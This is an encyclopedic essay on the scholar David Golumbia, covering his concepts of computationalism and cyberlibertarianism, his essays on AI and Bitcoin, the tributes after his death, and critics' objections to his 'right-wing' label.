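# David Golumbia's influence and legacy, and the main criticisms of his work

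## Golumbia's career, his two central concepts and the tributes after his death

David Golumbia (1963–2023) was an American scholar of literature and digital culture who wrote about the politics of computing. He argued that faith in computers strengthens institutions that already hold power, and that much of digital politics serves the right even when its advocates consider themselves left-wing. He made these arguments in the books *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), *The Politics of Bitcoin* (2016) and *Cyberlibertarianism*, which the University of Minnesota Press published in November 2024, fourteen months after his death.

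Golumbia's work relies mainly on two concepts. "Computationalism" was his name for the belief that minds, language and society are fundamentally computation, and for the authority that institutions draw from it. "Cyberlibertarianism", a word he took from the philosopher of technology Langdon Winner, is the belief that democratic governments do not or should not have the power to oversee digital technology.

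### From financial software to literary studies

Golumbia worked in financial software in the 1990s and then left the industry for good, according to his friend David Gerard (2023), who writes about cryptocurrency. The University of Virginia, his employer when his first book came out, said he had been a software designer for more than ten years. In 2010 he joined the English department at Virginia Commonwealth University in Richmond. The department's notice of his death, *Community mourns the passing of colleague and friend, David Golumbia* (2023), also lists him as a founding faculty member of its Media, Art and Text program.

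Golumbia's books are about software, money and law, but he used a literary critic's method. He read manifestos, slogans and computer systems as texts with a history, and asked whose interests their wording served.

### Computationalism

Philosophers of mind already used "computationalism" to mean that thinking is a kind of computing. Golumbia extended the term to society and politics, and added a claim about power. In *The Cultural Logic of Computation*, he asked what happens when corporations, governments and schools adopt computationalism "as a working philosophy", rather than what computers do for the individuals who own them. He concluded that computers help these institutions far more than they help anyone resist them.

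One of his examples is customer-relationship-management software, which companies use to record and steer their dealings with each buyer. Golumbia argued that designers build these tools to manage customers' behaviour, often against the customers' own interest and in favour of targets the company has worked out statistically, although vendors talk about meeting customers' needs. For instance, an agent taking a call from someone who wants to cancel a subscription might see a score for the caller's likely value and be allowed to offer only the discount that goes with it. The belief here is that the score counts as knowledge of the person, and the score has authority because the agent can't overrule it.

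*David Golumbia, In Memoriam* (De Vries and Lovink, 2023) quotes his attack on computational programmes in linguistics, which he thought grew out of "a furious need to show that computers can take over language". He also argued that whatever people cannot formalise is difficult to control mechanically, and that the champions of these programmes therefore came to regard it as having little value. A PopMatters review of *The Cultural Logic of Computation* adds that people who have had some control over data try to turn more and more of human experience into data.

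Golumbia did not deny that computers help individuals, but he argued that institutions gain more. This claim is difficult to settle because he relied on close reading and did not measure who gained how much. A reader could accept his point about customer databases and still doubt that institutions gain more overall. In *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, a long attack on Golumbia's last book, Anderson (2025) nevertheless calls his first "far more interesting, compelling, and rigorous".

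### Bitcoin as a test case

*The Politics of Bitcoin* is a short polemic that grew out of a talk Golumbia gave at the first MoneyLab conference in Amsterdam in April 2014. Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs on many machines, with no central bank. The summary in *Books by David Golumbia* gives the strong form of the book's thesis, that far-right political theory is common among Bitcoin's enthusiasts and is also part of the software's design.

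Golumbia's argument depends on a history that Lears retraces in *Bitcoin Vitalism and the Elixir of Life* (2025). In the 1960s the John Birch Society, an American anti-communist group, spread the idea that government and banking elites controlled the economy. Its publications complained that the Federal Reserve devalued the dollar while keeping sole control over issuing banknotes. Bitcoin's code limits the number of coins, and no authority can issue more. On Golumbia's reading, people who adopt the currency act on the Birch Society's complaint whether or not they have heard of the group. He thought the communal-sounding talk of "distributed authority" concealed a commitment to the sovereign individual whom no government may regulate. Lears relies on this history but says, slightly more cautiously, that Bitcoin's ideals "arguably" began there.

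### Cyberlibertarianism

Golumbia gave an early definition of his second concept, cyberlibertarianism, in his 2016 Bitcoin book. At its broadest, he wrote, it is something like the belief that freedom will emerge by itself from the growth of digital technology, so any attempt to regulate that growth must be hostile to freedom. By his last book he had shifted the emphasis from freedom to sovereignty, and described the core of cyberlibertarianism as the belief that digital technology "is or should be" beyond the reach of democratic governments.

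Those four words combine two claims, that laws cannot govern the internet and that they must not. Golumbia thought the two incompatible and accused digital enthusiasts of switching between them. The claims aren't strictly contradictory, since a person can think a law both futile and wrong. But he had a point, because someone who campaigns hard against a law presumably expects it to have some effect.

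His treatment of encryption illustrates the idea. Police with a warrant can search a filing cabinet, but some advocates of encrypted messaging want software that no government can open even with a warrant, and they call this privacy. Golumbia answered that lawyers and legislators had rarely if ever used the word in that sense. He left open whether the advocates might be right, but he objected that they treated the matter as settled when democracies had argued about the limits of privacy for hundreds of years.

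Winner coined the term "cyberlibertarianism" in a 1997 essay, "Cyberlibertarian Myths and the Prospects for Community". He wrote it in response to the "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", a 1994 manifesto by writers including George Gilder and Alvin Toffler. Winner described a set of ideas that joined "ecstatic enthusiasm for electronically mediated forms of living" to right-wing libertarian views of freedom, economics and social life. He also complained that the rhetoric was vague about power. In a passage that Fernhout (2010) posted to a discussion group, in *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*, Winner asks who stands to gain, who will lose and who gets to decide. Golumbia asked much the same questions about computing in 2009, before the term became central to his work.

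Ordinary libertarians apply roughly the same doctrine about the state to every subject, whether schools, guns or railways. Cyberlibertarianism in Golumbia's sense concerns only digital technology, and people can fall into it while rejecting the rest of libertarianism. Someone may want public health care and strong unions and still regard any law on online platforms as an attack on liberty. Golumbia thought even "belief system" too generous a phrase, because the principles conflict by requiring everything to be both private and open. He described a stock of slogans that limit debate to variations on right-wing positions. This use of the word is wider than Winner's, since it includes people who do not knowingly hold any libertarian view, and they cannot rebut the charge simply by saying they are not libertarians.

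Cyberlibertarianism is much closer to the "Californian Ideology", a phrase the media scholars Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron introduced in 1995 for a mixture of market economics and "hippie artisanship". Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives society down a fixed path, held the mixture together, and hostility to the state let radicals and reactionaries share it. Golumbia drew on their essay and acknowledged that scholars treat the two terms as near-synonyms. He preferred Winner's term, "cyberlibertarianism", mainly because "Californian Ideology" suggests that the ideas operate only in California.

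*Cyberlibertarianism* applies the concept to nearly the whole of digital politics. According to the publisher's summary, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *David Golumbia, Cyberlibertarianism*, right-wing ideology was part of the digital world's technical and social construction from the start. Golumbia wanted democracies to regain the power to decide which technologies are good for their citizens, through regulation, licensing or, for some technologies, abolition. In Publishers Weekly's review, *Cyberlibertarianism*, the reviewer called the book "hit-or-miss" and was most persuaded by Golumbia's argument that talk of "digital rights" serves business by obstructing regulation.

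### The tributes of September 2023

Golumbia died of cancer on 14 September 2023, aged 60. His friend George Justice, a scholar of English literature, announced the death on Twitter, which Justice wrote that Golumbia "pretty much hated". The tributes came largely from friends, colleagues and people who had interviewed or published him. They are good evidence that he was esteemed, but only weak evidence that he had influence outside that circle. One reader who commented under Gerard's post called his influence both "enormous" and "underappreciated", but named no work that Golumbia had shaped.

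Gerard went beyond general praise and named a specific debt that readers can check. His *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017) has a chapter on bitcoin's roots in the conspiratorial fringe of libertarianism, and he wrote that *The Politics of Bitcoin* "did the hard bits for me". He acknowledged this in a footnote to the chapter and used Golumbia's reference list to find sources. Gerard sent Golumbia a copy and the two became friends, though they never met in person. Golumbia was also the first to use Gerard's book as a college text.

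Gerard also disagreed mildly with Golumbia. He said Golumbia's broad view was that social media, the internet and computers themselves were all mistakes. Gerard could "dispute the details on any of these" but found the arguments "pretty convincing". Gerard was a friend, and his summary is blunter than Golumbia's books. In 2009 Golumbia granted that computers can empower the people who use them, and in his last book he called for democratic control over technology, with abolition as one option among several.

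The technology critic Paris Marx (2023) valued Golumbia's foresight. Golumbia had traced the politics of cryptocurrency in a book by 2016, and it found new readers when prices soared some years later. Marx wrote that the bursting of the bubble proved Golumbia right "yet again". The collapse supports Golumbia's distrust of Bitcoin promoters' promises, but it has little bearing on whether the software is right-wing, since a currency can crash whatever its politics. Marx also wrote that some academics had tried to stifle Golumbia's work, but did not say who they were or how they had tried.

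Patricia de Vries and Geert Lovink wrote a memorial note for the Institute of Network Cultures, whose MoneyLab conference had given Golumbia a platform in 2014. They valued his earlier idea at least as much as the Bitcoin book, writing that for some people it is "still a shock that computers are cultural". They also credited him with being the first to analyse Bitcoin's protocols and code as a right-wing libertarian project. This claim is plausible, but people don't usually test such claims in a memorial note.

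Shortly before his death, Golumbia's colleagues at *boundary 2*, a journal of literary and cultural theory, had elected him to the six-person team that was to succeed Paul Bové, its longtime editor. De Boever (2023), in *In Memoriam*, called him a founding and driving force behind the journal's online arm, for which Golumbia solicited reviews and edited special issues. De Boever had first come across him in heated arguments on Twitter and was struck by how soft-spoken he was in person. Virginia Commonwealth University praised his "tireless and vocal" advocacy of faculty rights in its notice and referred readers to Gerard and Marx, two writers on technology, for tributes to his scholarship.

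### The last book and "Critique as Care"

Golumbia had worked on *Cyberlibertarianism* for years, but in August 2023 he told Gerard that it was "almost finished and now it's not clear it ever will be". Marx expected the editors to complete it, whereas *boundary 2*, which printed an excerpt, described it as his last complete manuscript. According to Anderson, the press went ahead because the manuscript had already passed peer review. Golumbia most likely left a full text but never gave it a final revision. Anderson acknowledges that illness may explain the book's tone and confused structure, but judges it as he would any other work from a university press.

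Justice wrote the foreword and called the book Golumbia's "magnum opus". In *The Problem With Cyberlibertarianism*, a January 2025 podcast episode from The Nation, Marx discussed the book with Chris Gilliard, who had written the essay "Luxury Surveillance" with Golumbia.

On 11 April 2025 the university held a discussion, *Critique as Care* (2025), of the book and of new projects inspired by Golumbia's work. A special issue of *boundary 2*'s online journal, edited by Norberto Gomez, Frankie Mastrangelo, Jonathan Nichols and Paul Robertson, followed under the same main title and with many of the same contributors. In the announcement, boundary 2 online's *Critique as Care* (2025), the journal associates both "critique" and "care" with Golumbia's work. The first essay appeared on 24 April, and others came out as they were ready. The contents page, boundary 2 online's *Critique as Care* (2025),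 lists pieces on the canon of video game studies and on private commerce's takeover of the public internet.

At least two contributors applied his ideas to subjects he had not covered. In the opening essay, Lears extends the Bitcoin genealogy back to medieval alchemy and finds in both a promise to restore lost vigour. Jeanette Vigliotti King, in boundary 2 online's *digital studies* section, applies the 2009 book to the #MeToo posts of October 2017. King argues that Facebook requires every user to follow the same format of profile picture, name and post, and that survivors of sexual violence used that uniformity to show their testimony to people who would not have looked for it.

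## Computationalism and its influence on criticism of AI

Golumbia's 2009 case against computationalism first addresses the belief that explicit rules can capture how people speak and think. He argued that people who hold this belief come to place less value on whatever the rules leave out, and that the organisations running the computers gain authority because they decide what counts. He later applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence in two essays. Other critics of AI have made similar arguments, but only a handful have a documented connection to him.

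### From grammar to power

Golumbia thought the belief behind computationalism was much older than computers. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of it that philosophers hold about the mind. The strong version is that the mind is a computational system, so a machine running the right program would have a mind too. The weak version is only that scientists have to describe thinking in computational terms. Golumbia granted that such terms fit part of what happens in brains, languages and societies. But he called all three "analog", meaning that they are matters of degree and rarely exact, which puts him against the strong version.

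Golumbia gave the linguist Noam Chomsky a central role in his account of computationalism. For Chomsky, a grammar is a finite list of rules for producing strings of symbols, and even a short list can produce infinitely many sentences. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks grammars by which sets of strings they can produce. The weakest type can't ensure that every opening bracket in a formula has a matching closing bracket when the brackets nest to any depth, but the next type can. The most powerful type can produce anything that a computer could. Golumbia argued that the hierarchy's ideological function was to place human and logical languages in a single system. An engineer who accepts this can treat English as an irregular kind of code.

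The second step is a change in what people value. Suppose a school buys software that grades essays by vocabulary, spelling and sentence length. A teacher may notice an original idea in a clumsy essay, but the software cannot score it, and after a few years the school may stop looking for originality. The third step follows quickly, because the office that runs the software now sets the standard for every classroom. In *Ravishing Regulations and Digital Bodies*, King quotes Golumbia's description of the result: however varied the input, the output is "unified, hierarchized, striated, authoritative".

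None of these steps follows logically from the one before. A linguist can write rules for word order and still think poetry is the best thing people do with language. Golumbia was describing how attitudes had developed, so his argument depends on his history being right, and a critic with first-hand knowledge of that history thought his account was wrong.

### Benzon's objection

Bill Benzon (2016), in *Golumbia Fails to Understand Chomsky, Computation, and Computational Linguistics*, focused on the book's chapter on Chomsky. Benzon had studied in the 1970s with David Hays, who led early work on machine translation at the RAND Corporation and gave computational linguistics its name. His main complaint was that Golumbia confused the mathematics of abstract machines with writing programs. Chomsky cared only about the mathematics, while computational linguists have to write programs that finish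 in a reasonable time with limited storage. Benzon illustrated the difference with chess and tic-tac-toe, which are both finite games and in theory equally trivial, though chess is vastly harder to program.

Golumbia wrote that computational linguistics "is almost indistinguishable from Chomskyan generativism", the programme of describing a language by the rules that generate its sentences. Benzon called this nonsense and had good evidence. Researchers were working on machine translation before Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures* in 1957. Hays's group used a different theory of grammar, and its specialists marked up the structure of Russian sentences by hand. A group at Berkeley under Sydney Lamb used a third and compiled a Russian-English dictionary of 300,000 words.

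Benzon also objected that Golumbia blurred two meanings of "hierarchy". Golumbia found it telling that Chomsky, who opposed hierarchies in politics, had built one in linguistics, and he described the word as a "trope of ordered, striated power". Benzon replied that a "Type-1 grammar cannot imprison a Type-2 grammar". He is right, because one grammar ranks above another when it can produce more kinds of string, which involves no political authority.

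Golumbia guessed on two smaller points. He suggested that American funding for machine translation dried up "perhaps" because of the pullback from Vietnam and Chomsky's opposition to the war. The standard explanation is that a committee that included Hays reported in 1966 that the work had not produced practical results, and Golumbia's own bibliography lists a history that gives this account. He also wrote, without offering figures, that Chomsky's theories tended to attract white men, while women and minority linguists tended to prefer other approaches. Benzon responded by naming several women who had led the Association for Computational Linguistics and citing comments he had gathered from linguists on Facebook. This evidence is also anecdotal, but the burden of proof was on Golumbia because he had made the claim.

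These corrections weaken the first step most. Golumbia can't treat Chomsky as the source of a field that others started without him and built partly in opposition to him. Golumbia's weaker claim holds up better. He argued that technically minded readers saw in Chomsky's work a way to bring language "under computational control", although Chomsky disclaimed that aim. The second step needs rewording because, as Benzon pointed out, computers can be analog, and engineers have put enormous effort into digital approximations of fuzzy things. The useful distinction is therefore between what an institution's system records and what it ignores. The school in the example could add a score for originality, and a critic would then have to ask who sets it.

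Benzon's objection doesn't affect the third step, since a company's database gives it power over its customers regardless of what Chomsky thought about grammar. Benzon had not read the whole book and did not present his piece as a review of it. He also noted that people can spend their careers computing with language and never believe that calculation explains the world. This point applies to the whole book, because it means Golumbia has to show that the belief influences each institution and can't infer this from the institution's use of computers.

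Chatbots have since also weakened the first step. ChatGPT's developers trained it to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, rather than programming it with a linguist's rules, and it copes well with idiom, vagueness and half-finished sentences. If "language is analog" was a forecast that computers would handle language badly, it was wrong. The argument about power doesn't depend on that forecast and may be stronger without it, because a system that works well probably gives its owner more authority than one that works badly.

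### "The Great White Robot God"

Golumbia wrote his first essay on AI, "The Great White Robot God: Artificial General Intelligence and White Supremacy", after his 2016 book on Bitcoin and before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In it he criticizes the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He explained the argument in an interview with the podcast Parallax Views.

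The essay grew out of his interest in the New Atheists, a group of writers against religion, and especially in Sam Harris, who had become involved in disputes about race and IQ. Golumbia saw the same temperament in Silicon Valley and in the alt-right, the loose online far right of those years. He said both gave rationality an almost religious standing and looked down on emotion. AGI and race seem to be connected by the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. People who expect a machine to have more of it than any human assume that minds can be placed on one scale, as do people who rank races by IQ.

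Golumbia applied this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI and is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Golumbia argued that Yudkowsky's thinking fits with that of the alt-right, although Yudkowsky firmly distances himself from it.

"Dovetails" describes a connection too weak to support much of an argument. Two groups can share an assumption for different reasons, and a person can rank chess programs, or even students, by ability without believing anything about race. To make a stronger case, Golumbia would need evidence that racial ideas shaped the goal of AGI, or that belief in AGI makes people more receptive to those ideas. His point about the single scale is still useful because it gives readers something to check whenever a company announces that a machine is "smarter" than people.

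In the same interview he called the popular conception of AI philosophically incoherent, and the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil's prediction of runaway technological change, crankery. These judgements concern what machines can do, and they have aged badly. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. Nobody can now dismiss people who expected machines to do intellectual work at that level as cranks, though the result doesn't show that intelligence is one quantity or that Kurzweil's predictions are right in detail.

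### "ChatGPT Should Not Exist"

Golumbia published his second essay on 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Fest sets out the essay's argument at length in *Teaching Without Computers*, a September 2026 talk to colleagues at Hartwick College.

The essay centers on a tweet that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had posted ten days earlier: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who used it for a language model that strings words together by probability, with no intention to communicate. Golumbia reasoned that such a system produces text that looks meaningful without understanding itself to mean anything, and that if people are stochastic parrots too, human speech also only looks meaningful. He called this view nihilism and thought that generative AI was built on it. He wrote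 that the despair writers and artists felt about these programs was "the point", and connected it with what the historian Fritz Stern, writing about the origins of fascism, had called the politics of cultural despair. He concluded that nobody who cared about human life would build such things.

Altman's tweet is in effect a statement of strong computationalism, so the essay continues Golumbia's 2009 argument. But Altman may have been joking. He may also have meant nearly the opposite, that people do produce meaning and do it by prediction, in which case the comparison credits the machine with more without making human speech less meaningful. Golumbia reads the tweet as nihilistic only by assuming that Altman accepted the critics' account of what a parrot lacks. Many creative workers did feel the despair Golumbia describes, but that is poor evidence of what engineers intended.

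Golumbia's claim about meaning doesn't depend on how capable the programs are. Even if a machine can prove a theorem, a philosopher can still ask whether it meant anything by the proof. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses that question using the work of the computer scientist Terry Winograd and his co-author Fernando Flores, who argued in 1986 that a computation gets its meaning from the people who use it. Their view, like Golumbia's, is that the program understands nothing by itself, but it also suggests a reply to him. If use supplies meaning, then a letter that someone drafts with a chatbot, corrects and sends means what the sender means by it.

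Fest applies the essay to teaching. He argues that a writing course assumes students have something to communicate, and that a chatbot that writes for them removes the reason for the course. In the spring of 2026 he moved all written work into class and on to paper. He had to cut about a third of the content from two courses, but says everything else improved and his grading time fell by about 40%. His evidence is one semester of his own teaching. He had also banned laptops and phones from most of his classes for over a decade, so Golumbia probably gave him a better reason for a policy he already favoured. Fest admires the essay but calls it "criminally under-read and under-cited", which is a good reason not to overstate its influence.

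### Debts and parallels

The best-documented connection is with Chris Gilliard, a critic of surveillance technology. *Luxury Surveillance*, an essay he wrote with Golumbia that was excerpted by The Living Library, compares a fitness watch with the ankle monitor that a court may order someone to wear. Both collect intimate data about the wearer's body. Some people pay hundreds of dollars for the sleek watch, while people on probation have to wear the bulky monitor and often have to pay for it too. The comparison fits Golumbia's older argument, since the watch's owner feels free while an institution still gets the data.

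Gilliard kept working on the idea. In an Atlantic article summarised in IAPP's *Op-ed* (2022), Gilliard warned that employers, governments and abusive partners were already turning such devices against their buyers. Gilliard's book *Luxury Surveillance* was forthcoming from MIT Press at the time of Navaroli's (2025) interview with Gilliard in *Through to Thriving*. The book clearly develops from the essay, but two people wrote the essay, and nothing in it credits Golumbia alone with the central idea.

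In *Challenging Tech's Imagined Future*, Gilliard (2023) attacked Altman's suggestion that each user should be able to have a chatbot with the politics that user prefers, arguing that "each user" includes fascists. Gilliard cited Langdon Winner for the claim that technology has a politics. The essay parallels Golumbia's work, which Gilliard knew well, but does not mention him.

Elsewhere, writers have mostly applied Golumbia's concepts to subjects other than AI. King's #MeToo essay in the memorial special issue borrows his advice that "we have to learn how to critique even that which helps us". Jeffrey Vagle's *Taking the Politics of Technology Seriously*, an early 2025 post on a legal blog, names Golumbia once, in a list of people who saw the darker side of cyberlibertarianism early. Vagle counts him among the important critics but relies on him little in the argument. He takes the definition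 of cyberlibertarianism from Winner, then proposes a new term, "Silicon Valley Ideology", for the mixture of free-market and anti-democratic ideas that he thinks reached the White House with Donald Trump's second term.

The account of AGI most similar to "The Great White Robot God" is by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism, which they think drive the race to build AGI. Their paper, which DAIR presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, connects that goal with eugenics. Golumbia had also linked AGI to the ranking of human beings. The similarity alone is not evidence that he influenced them, and Torres said at an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the concept came out of writing the paper with Gebru. Gebru's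 influence on Golumbia is easier to show, because his ChatGPT essay relies on the phrase "stochastic parrot", which comes from another paper she co-wrote.

Two other writers on race and AI have parallels with Golumbia, but this is weak evidence of his influence because many people in the field were asking about race at the same time. Katz (2020), in *Artificial Whiteness*, treats AI as a political project tied to white supremacy. Public Books' review *The Manifest Destiny of Computing* quotes Katz's reply to an AI enthusiast who had proposed robots as a replacement for slaves, which was that there was "no clearer testament to the whiteness of the AI-expert industry". Syed Mustafa Ali's *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”* connects fears that AI will end humanity with a sense of crisis about whiteness.

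The same caution applies to his main concept, computationalism. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) uses the similar term "computational ideology" for the habit of seeing computation as an independent force rather than as something people built, but the paper credits the idea to a 2014 work by Berry.

### AI and the last book

*Cyberlibertarianism* contains little about AI. In *The Uses of Disorder*, a sympathetic review, Alexander Galloway calls this the one thing Golumbia may have overlooked, and supposes he left it out because the book was already long. Galloway extends the book's thesis to AI himself, arguing that current AI is "inherently cyberlibertarian" because it needs enormous stocks of "putatively free data", unhindered by copyright or ownership. Companies defend taking this material as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission,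 and then keep the profits. Galloway compares this to what Marx called primitive accumulation, the seizure of common resources that gave early capitalists their start.

Galloway also makes a more speculative argument. Some image generators use randomness to produce a picture, and he sees in this the cyberlibertarian pattern of a new order emerging from disorder. The analogy proves little, since opinion polling also depends on random samples and isn't generally considered libertarian.

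The argument from data is much better, though "inherently" goes too far. A developer could pay for every text in a training set, and a government could build a model from material it had legally seized. Both models would need as much data as ChatGPT, but neither would depend on keeping the state from interfering. Galloway has identified a common business practice that rests on the cyberlibertarian premise that anyone may take whatever is online and the law should not interfere.

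AI executives who ask to be regulated are a harder case for the thesis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, outlined laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Neither Golumbia nor Galloway considered this case. Amodei assumes that governments can control AI and says that they should. Cyberlibertarians deny one or both of those claims, so the label doesn't fit him on this subject.

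A defender of Golumbia might answer that large companies welcome rules they can help write, and that smaller rivals will find those rules harder to meet. That may be true, but it is a different accusation. If opposing regulation and requesting it both count as cyberlibertarian, no executive could escape the charge. Galloway's narrower point is easier to defend, because a company can want strict safety laws and still insist on free use of other people's writing. Testing that point would require looking at what the same company says about copyright. The objection is weaker against computationalism than against cyberlibertarianism, because Golumbia used computationalism to criticize governments as well as companies. A state that licenses AI models and then uses them to decide who gets a benefit or a visa has regulated the technology while gaining the kind of power that worried him in 2009.

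## Whether "right-wing" is the right label

Golumbia put "right-wing" in the subtitle of his last book and applied it to people who consider themselves left-wing. In an interview, Simanowski and Golumbia (2016), in *Computerization always promotes centralization even as it promotes decentralization*, he even gave four reasons for counting hacker groups such as Anonymous as right-wing activists. His general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

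1. Cyberlibertarians want digital technology to be beyond democratic oversight.
2. Weakening that oversight serves business and the political right.
3. People can help to weaken it without intending to serve either.
4. The movement is therefore right-wing, whatever its members believe.

In VCU News' *VCU professor discusses 'The Politics of Bitcoin'* (2016), Golumbia complained that digital causes end up with "people with one kind of politics working hard to advance a politics" opposed to their interests. He was thinking of friends who mostly shared his views and insisted that Bitcoin would help bring about socialism, but had trouble explaining how.

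Few people would deny that this can happen, but the conclusion is harder to accept because "right-wing" can describe an idea's origin, its effects, or the beliefs of the people who hold it, and these can differ. Otto von Bismarck, a conservative, introduced state health insurance in Germany in 1883, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Social democrats later became some of its firmest defenders, and few people would now call someone right-wing for supporting it.

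### Origins, effects and beliefs

Michael Munger, reviewing the Bitcoin book for the Independent Institute, thought Golumbia was judging Bitcoin by its origins. He summed up the reasoning as "the fruit of the poisonous tree must also be poisonous", and replied that by that logic Hitler's diet would discredit vegetarianism. Munger favours free markets, but he called Golumbia's 2009 book "well done".

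Golumbia wrote that Bitcoin and its underlying technology "satisfy needs that make sense only in the context of right-wing politics". Munger's counterexample is Somalia, where people can't rely on banks to clear payments or on lawyers to complete contracts. Wanting to receive money there from a cousin abroad makes sense under any politics, so the example refutes Golumbia's "only", even if Bitcoin meets that need badly.

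Munger also pointed out that the thinkers Golumbia grouped together disagreed with one another. Ayn Rand and Murray Rothbard hated each other, but that is a weak reason not to group them, since members of any movement quarrel. Milton Friedman is a better example because he accepted the need for a centrally managed currency, which Bitcoin's promoters reject.

Golumbia had a stronger argument about effects. He told VCU News that newcomers drawn in by talk of revolution soon hear that the Federal Reserve steals from ordinary workers to enrich bankers, which may prime them to believe the same story from the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. In a blog post quoted by Bitcoin Magazine's *"The Politics of Bitcoin" Offers a Flawed and Misleading Partisan View* (2016), he similarly worried that Bitcoin spreads right-wing ideas without making their associations explicit. On this account, Bitcoin's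 origins matter because people who take up the software still encounter the old ideas. Researchers could test this by asking people what they think of the Federal Reserve before and after they buy Bitcoin. Golumbia's evidence was mostly what promoters wrote and what his acquaintances told him.

Munger's summary leaves out Golumbia's concession, quoted in a sympathetic review by Berfrois (2017), that some people in blockchain communities are not on the right and that the technology could serve other purposes. Golumbia doubted that this minority could resist political values "very literally coded into the software itself". The code does limit the number of coins, but it doesn't contain the theory that central bankers are thieves, and a user can accept the limit without believing the theory.

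As for beliefs, some enthusiasts accept the label. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that "crypto is a right wing idea", according to the notes to Tech Won't Save Us' *Bitcoin is a Right-Wing Technology*. *Lefties Contemplate the Pain of "Cyberlibertarianism"*, the libertarian magazine Reason's response to an essay Golumbia wrote for the socialist magazine Jacobin, called the digital revolution "very libertarian-at-heart". It cited home-printed guns, online gambling and a currency outside government control as evidence.

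These admissions are some evidence for Golumbia's label, because neither Andreessen nor Reason wanted to help him. But Andreessen was speaking only of cryptocurrency, and Reason said "libertarian", which isn't quite the same as "right-wing". Many conservatives, for example, would ban online gambling. Reason and Golumbia do agree that enthusiasm for digital technology doesn't fit with left-wing politics. In Reason's view, this is because the left really wants a central authority to manage people's choices.

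### From Tim May to Wikipedia

The label fits some of Golumbia's targets much better than others. It clearly fits Tim May, an engineer and a leading member of the cypherpunks, who promoted encryption as a defence against governments. His 1992 "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" predicted that encryption would transform the state's ability to tax and to control trade. Galloway says Golumbia documents May's virulent bigotry against Black people, Jews and Latinos, and tries to show why it paired so easily with his libertarianism. May was right-wing in his beliefs and in the effects he hoped for, but his politics don't determine what encryption does for a union organiser who uses it to keep her employer from reading her messages.

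Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights advocate, is much harder to classify. The publisher's description of *Cyberlibertarianism*, reproduced by Progressive Geographies, lists him among the "seemingly positive voices" that have worked to hamper regulation. Golumbia accused him and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig of "thinly reasoned arguments" about the selfishness of creators who want to be paid. Yet Doctorow has long urged governments to break up the largest technology companies, and in 2022 he and Rebecca Giblin published *Chokepoint Capitalism*, about how large companies underpay artists. Only his support for weaker copyright resembles the first premise, and even there a legislature would have to pass the reforms.

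Golumbia's complaint against danah boyd, a scholar of technology, seems to be more about institutions than opinions. boyd founded the research institute Data & Society, which Golumbia included in a group of "quasi-academic bodies with strong industry ties", noting that Microsoft Research had originally sponsored it. Corporate funding is a good reason to check whether research favors the funder, but it is poor evidence that a researcher wants technology to be free of the law. *A Sociology of Dragons* (boyd and Doyuran, 2025) is an interview that followed boyd's talk on the difficulties of pursuing responsible AI, an odd subject for someone who thinks nobody should oversee technology. Galloway admits that calling Doctorow or boyd a reactionary is "more labored" than calling Elon Musk or Peter Thiel one.

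Whether the label fits Wikipedia depends on which sense of it one uses. In the Jacobin essay, which The Living Library excerpted, Golumbia listed Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales among the overt libertarians. That gives Wikipedia a partly libertarian origin, although volunteers of every political persuasion write it. Golumbia also complained that Wikipedia has consistently disparaged the idea that creators, especially academics, should own their work. Wikipedia's effects are mixed, since large companies profit from the free text, but it also benefits students who could never have afforded an encyclopedia.

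Wikipedia also doesn't seem to want to escape democratic oversight. In January 2012 it closed its English-language pages for a day to protest the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill in the US Congress, and urged American readers to contact their representatives. People who lobby a legislature accept that it has the power to decide. A defender of Golumbia could answer that the protest still served Google, and Galloway thinks campaigns of this sort typically help Silicon Valley at Hollywood's expense. "Whoever wins, we lose," he adds. But if there were large companies on both sides, the fact that the protest helped some of them doesn't show that it was right-wing.

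### What "left" and "right" mean

In *David Golumbia's Cyberlibertarianism*, Patrick Anderson objects that Golumbia never defines "left-wing" and "right-wing" precisely, so in practice they mean "good" and "bad". He says Golumbia's chapter on Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for users' posts, labels the two sides instead of arguing for a position. Anderson has a personal stake, because Golumbia had criticised his scholarship on the cypherpunks, but the objection doesn't depend on that.

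Golumbia did come close to a definition in a passage on the 1960s, where he called equality one of the "bedrock principles of left politics" and arguably its defining one, ranging from voting rights and public education to communism. Galloway adds that Golumbia's own politics centred on a robust democratic state with strong public institutions and educated citizens. Anderson therefore overstates his case. But to apply a definition based on equality, Golumbia would have to ask whether each digital cause makes people more or less equal, and he often asked instead whether it limits the government. The two questions can have different answers, because a regulation such as a copyright law that helps a film studio collect damages from a teenager doesn't make anyone more equal.

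Galloway, who admires the book, sees a related difficulty. Many of Golumbia's targets are what he calls "mainline liberals", and they use that name themselves. In the United States today, "liberal" roughly means someone on the moderate left. Golumbia's argument relies on the older meaning associated with the English philosopher John Locke, in which liberalism stands for individual liberty, private property and markets. Galloway thinks the argument succeeds, though he sometimes had to retrace every step before he was persuaded.

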